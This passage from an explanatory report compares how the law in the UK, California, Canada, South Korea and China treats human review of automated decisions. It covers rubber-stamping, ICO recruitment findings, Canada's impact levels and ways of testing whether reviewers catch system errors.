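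A wrong rejection doesn't necessarily violate anyone's rights, but a pattern of them might amount to discrimination. Suppose the 60 wrongly rejected applicants were 30 women and 30 men, and the recruiters reversed the rejections of 5 women and 10 men. The gap would be 17 percentage points, but its margin of error would be about 21 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 140 wrongly rejected applicants of each sex, and finding that many would take a random sample of roughly 4,700 applications. Planting known errors, as with sentinel items, would be quicker, and the employer could use fictional applications so that no real person lost an interview.

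A provider's own measure of fairness may not be enough to establish whether a system is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that treats its system as fair if it selects each group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the system fails the test. Picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer has to judge whether such a small difference is meaningful, and the conclusion under EU discrimination law may differ from the result of the provider's test, because the law relies more on context than on fixed ratios.

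The employer would also need to test whether recruiters notice when the system breaks down. It could run a drill on old applications with one input set to zero, the fault that occurred in Allegheny County, and record whether anyone reports it, how long they take and whether they have the power to stop the system. Recruiters who notice the fault but keep working to meet a manager's deadline would fail the test, and more training wouldn't solve that problem.

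Small employers couldn't afford all this, and many hire too few people to produce useful numbers. The provider could run the tests with recruiters from several customers and share the results. But an employer that gave its recruiters twice as many applications to review in the same time couldn't assume the results applied to them.

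## Human review in the law of other countries

Governments outside the EU also use human review as a safeguard, but its legal consequences vary. In Britain and California, a company that gives a person a real part in a decision avoids duties it would otherwise owe to the people affected. Canadian federal departments must follow their government's rules whether or not an official reviews an automated system's output, and an official must make the final decision in the most serious cases.

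The timing of review also varies. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. An employee who checks every refusal before it goes out, and catches a fifth of the errors, corrects 20. The organisation could instead send out the refusals unchecked and review only those that people challenge. If half of the wrongly refused applicants object and a tenth of the others do, the reviewer has 140 cases, 50 of them wrong. Because the reviewer has more time for each case and errors are more common, they might catch 60% of the errors and correct 30.

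At those catch rates, review on request corrects more errors only if more than a third of the wrongly refused applicants object. That many might not, since only about 40% of recipients made contact in the Robodebt pilots. Review on request also misses wrong approvals, because applicants don't appeal when they get the loan.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including Article 22 on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. They cover companies and most public bodies.

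Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must give the person information about it, let them put their case, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

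The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more detail in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations, and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person, because spot checks would leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human review.

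The draft dates from March 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO expected to publish the final version that summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The law is therefore in force without a final official interpretation of its most important word. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect before 2027.

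#### Employers who thought they had human review

The ICO has also looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

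In the ICO's main example, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can open each candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on green candidates and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. One vacancy can therefore produce both human and automated decisions. A manager who works this way may catch unsuitable candidates rated green, but will almost never notice suitable ones rated red.

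The ICO lets employers either give every candidate meaningful review or accept that their decisions are automated and provide the required safeguards. The second option may take much less time. Reading 500 applications for five minutes each takes about 42 hours, but if 20 rejected candidates ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the total is 10 hours. The law may therefore lead some employers to drop weak review altogether, which would at least give candidates a right to challenge the result.

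#### Police and intelligence services

The same test of meaningful involvement applies to the police, under provisions that also took full effect in February 2026, according to the official text of *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The police can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. They must do this even if the person affected does not know to ask for a review.

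The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. Apparently, an officer who could reject decisions but never did would be enough to stop them from counting as entirely automated.

### California and the rest of the United States

California's privacy agency has written rules for businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions. The rules don't bind government agencies. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* confirms that the rules passed legal review. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions, according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance* (2025),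 so consumers can't yet rely on those duties in December 2026.

The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the definition of that involvement. The reviewer must

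- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This is close to the British draft but is part of the regulations themselves. The agency first proposed broader coverage, then narrowed it in May 2025 after heavy criticism.

If a decision falls within the rules, the consumer can generally opt out of the technology, unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. National Law Review explains that this reviewer must also understand the output and consider any relevant information the consumer provides to support the appeal. Unlike opting out, which avoids the system's judgement, an appeal requires a person to disagree with a judgement already made, and the heart-sound and mammogram experiments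 found that people are drawn towards the system's answer.

#### Dismissals

California also has a new law on discipline and dismissal, SB 947, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). He had vetoed an earlier attempt in 2025. From 1 July 2027, employers can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. Employers that rely primarily on one must have a human review the decision, notify the worker and meet requirements on access to data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

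The law firm briefing *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* describes the required review as "human corroboration", which suggests the reviewer needs some support for the dismissal beyond the system's output. A manager who approves a dismissal without reading anything creates a bigger problem for the employer here than under the British rules. If the approval is worthless, the employer has arguably relied solely on the system, which the law forbids. A British employer could lawfully make the same decision by offering the safeguards.

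Much will depend on the word "primarily". An employer could avoid the duty to review by claiming that a productivity score was only one of several factors. A worker would have trouble disproving this without knowing how often managers departed from the score.

#### Colorado and federal policy

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. Its original text let people appeal harmful decisions in areas such as lending and employment, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law before it took effect, so the 2024 text may not reflect what Colorado companies must do now.

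US federal law gives people no general right to have a person review an automated decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence includes the idea of keeping a human in the loop, but critics consider the federal strategy too aspirational and too weak on accountability. A rejected applicant can't enforce a policy framework, so human review by private companies is voluntary where neither a state law nor an industry-specific rule applies. States including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building stronger frameworks for their own agencies, with human review among the obligations.

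### Canada

Canada's rules for federal departments are based on how much harm a decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces" an official's judgement in an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases where an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the Directive by adding a reviewer.

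Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results. The score places the system at one of four levels, based on factors such as the effect on people's rights, health and finances, and how long the effect lasts. The table gives the requirements as of April 2024.

| Impact level | Likely effect of a decision | Who can make the decision | Staff training |
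|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | The system alone | None |
| II | Moderate and short-term | The system alone | Documentation |
| III | High and difficult to reverse | A person must make the final decision | Documentation and courses |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person must make the final decision | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |

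A later amendment, listed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), adds approval to the steps for completing an assessment. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) still uses the four levels and requires peer review for systems at level II and above.

The Directive covers simple rule-based systems, so it would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt. The scheme's level would have depended on the department's own answers, but a false debt of thousands of dollars could plausibly have put it at level III, where the software couldn't have made the final decision. It is less clear whether the British draft would cover such a scheme. The ICO doesn't count a system as making a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Averaging somebody's income is more than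 that, but an agency could argue otherwise.

### A refusal approved in ten seconds

Suppose a model recommends refusing an application, and an employee approves the refusal ten seconds later without opening the file. In the British and Californian versions of this example, the application is to a large property company for a flat, and in the Canadian version it is to a federal department for a benefit.

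| | United Kingdom | California, from January 2027 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the rules bind | Companies and public bodies | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Federal departments |
| Whether the approval counts as human involvement | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear at levels III and IV; none needed at levels I and II |
| What the applicant can demand if it doesn't count | An explanation of the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result | Information about the system's use, and an opt-out or a human appeal | An explanation and any existing route of appeal |
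| What changes if it does count | Those safeguards don't apply | Those rights don't apply | The same explanation and appeal remain |

The British answer rests on the ICO's very similar example of the red candidates. But no court has to follow that example, and neither the Act nor the draft sets a minimum time. The employee's speed is good evidence only if the case needed more time. If the applicant had left out a compulsory document, ten seconds could be enough to confirm that.

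If the approval doesn't count, the British applicant has fairly strong rights. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organisations to explain which factors influenced the particular decision. A new reviewer should look at the original data and anything the applicant adds. The organisation has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

In California, the employee may know how to read the score and have the power to reject it, but would struggle to show that they analyzed other relevant information in ten seconds without opening the file. How much analysis the regulations require is unsettled. A business could argue that a glance at a summary screen is enough, and that argument cannot be tested through enforcement until these duties begin in 2027.

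The Canadian department could argue that a person did make the final decision, since the Directive doesn't specify how much thought this takes. But the Directive requires "specific human intervention points" at levels III and IV, and approving a decision without considering the file probably doesn't qualify. Either way, the applicant is owed an explanation. However, the Directive is an internal government policy, and its penalties apply to institutions and officials. As for recourse, it only entitles applicants to be told about existing ways to challenge the decision.

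In Britain and California, the company first decides whether its own review was meaningful, and if it decides that it was, it won't offer the applicant the safeguards. The applicant sees only the refusal and can't tell if the review took just ten seconds. The ICO's advice to keep a record of how a person was involved could help if the record contains more than the reviewer's name and a ticked box.

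### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in listed areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Article 34 requires companies that provide these systems or services to have people manage and supervise them. The companies must also have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users, and must document what they have done. Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the supervision duty concerns the system as a whole, so a company might comply without having anyone read each refusal.

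Since March 2024, Korean privacy law has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it. If the refusal is justified, the organisation must stop applying the decision or take a step such as having a person reprocess the case.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, gives a similar right in Article 24. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The article doesn't say who must then decide, though in practice it would presumably have to be a person. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms also require platforms to let staff intervene in what their pages show, but this requirement doesn't give individuals a right to have a person review decisions about them.

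The ten-second approval is also a problem for both countries' privacy laws, because a right to refuse a fully automated decision gives people little protection if an organisation can get around it by having somebody click "approve".

### Whether the rules require proof that reviewers catch errors

The British articles, California's definition of human involvement and the Canadian Directive regulate what reviewers know, what they look at and what they have the power to change. None of them requires an organisation to measure how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch. The conditions they set are sensible, but participants in the heart-sound study largely met them and still missed many errors.

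Canada requires the most testing. Departments must test data and models for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes on a schedule, and publish information on the system's effectiveness. Monitoring could reveal that officials are missing bad decisions, if the department independently checks a sample of decisions. But the Directive doesn't require departments to measure the officials' performance separately, and the level IV check is that staff have completed their training, not that they can find a mistake afterwards.

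The ICO recommends that organisations track what happens when people ask for human intervention. If reviewers regularly change decisions, the system may have a fault. But a low rate of changes does not show that the system works well. In the earlier example, where 50 of 140 challenges were justified, a reviewer who corrected 30 decisions would alert the organisation to a problem, while one who deferred to the system and corrected 3 would make the same system look excellent.

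Spatola similarly criticizes American policy, arguing that lawmakers ask whether a person can technically intervene, but not whether that person is in a position to notice a failure. In his research, systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and those people then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. If that holds in government offices, an official who passed a test in January might fail it in December. He recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and monitoring for over-reliance once it is in use.

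Small organisations would struggle to meet such a legal duty, as they would with the hiring tests described earlier. A regulator could reserve the duty for large organisations and serious decisions, much as Canada reserves its strictest rules for levels III and IV.

### What is known about the effect of law on behaviour

A country's stricter legal duty doesn't show that people there review AI more carefully. British guidance, for example, had long held that rubber-stamping didn't count as human involvement, and Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) already described advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. Years later, the ICO still found employers doing much what this guidance warned against when recruiting. The ICO looked at how the employers worked, not at how many candidates they wrongly rejected,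 so its findings don't show how much harm the weak review did.

None of the experiments in earlier sections isolates the effect of law. The participants were German-speaking doctors and students, Pakistani doctors, Greek teachers and American laypeople, but each group had a different task and a system with a different error rate. If the Greek teachers corrected more errors than the Pakistani doctors, the task, pay or training could explain the difference as easily as the law. Surveys that compare trust between countries don't isolate the effect of law either, and they measure attitudes instead of reliance. Trust could also affect the law, because voters who distrust AI may elect governments that regulate it more strictly.

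Changes in the law offer a better chance of finding out. Britain's new articles aren't ideal for this, because the ICO regards them as clarifying what human involvement already meant. Comparing British organisations before and after February 2026 would mostly show whether they automate more decisions now that the law is more permissive.

California's dismissal law may be more informative. A company with warehouses in California and Nevada could use the same software in both, but from July 2027 the new duties would apply only in California. Before and after that date, researchers could give managers in both states files with planted errors and compare how many errors they catch and how many sound recommendations they reject. If the Californian managers improved more, the law would be a likely cause. The comparison would fail if the company adopted the Californian procedure everywhere, which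 many employers might do to avoid running two systems.
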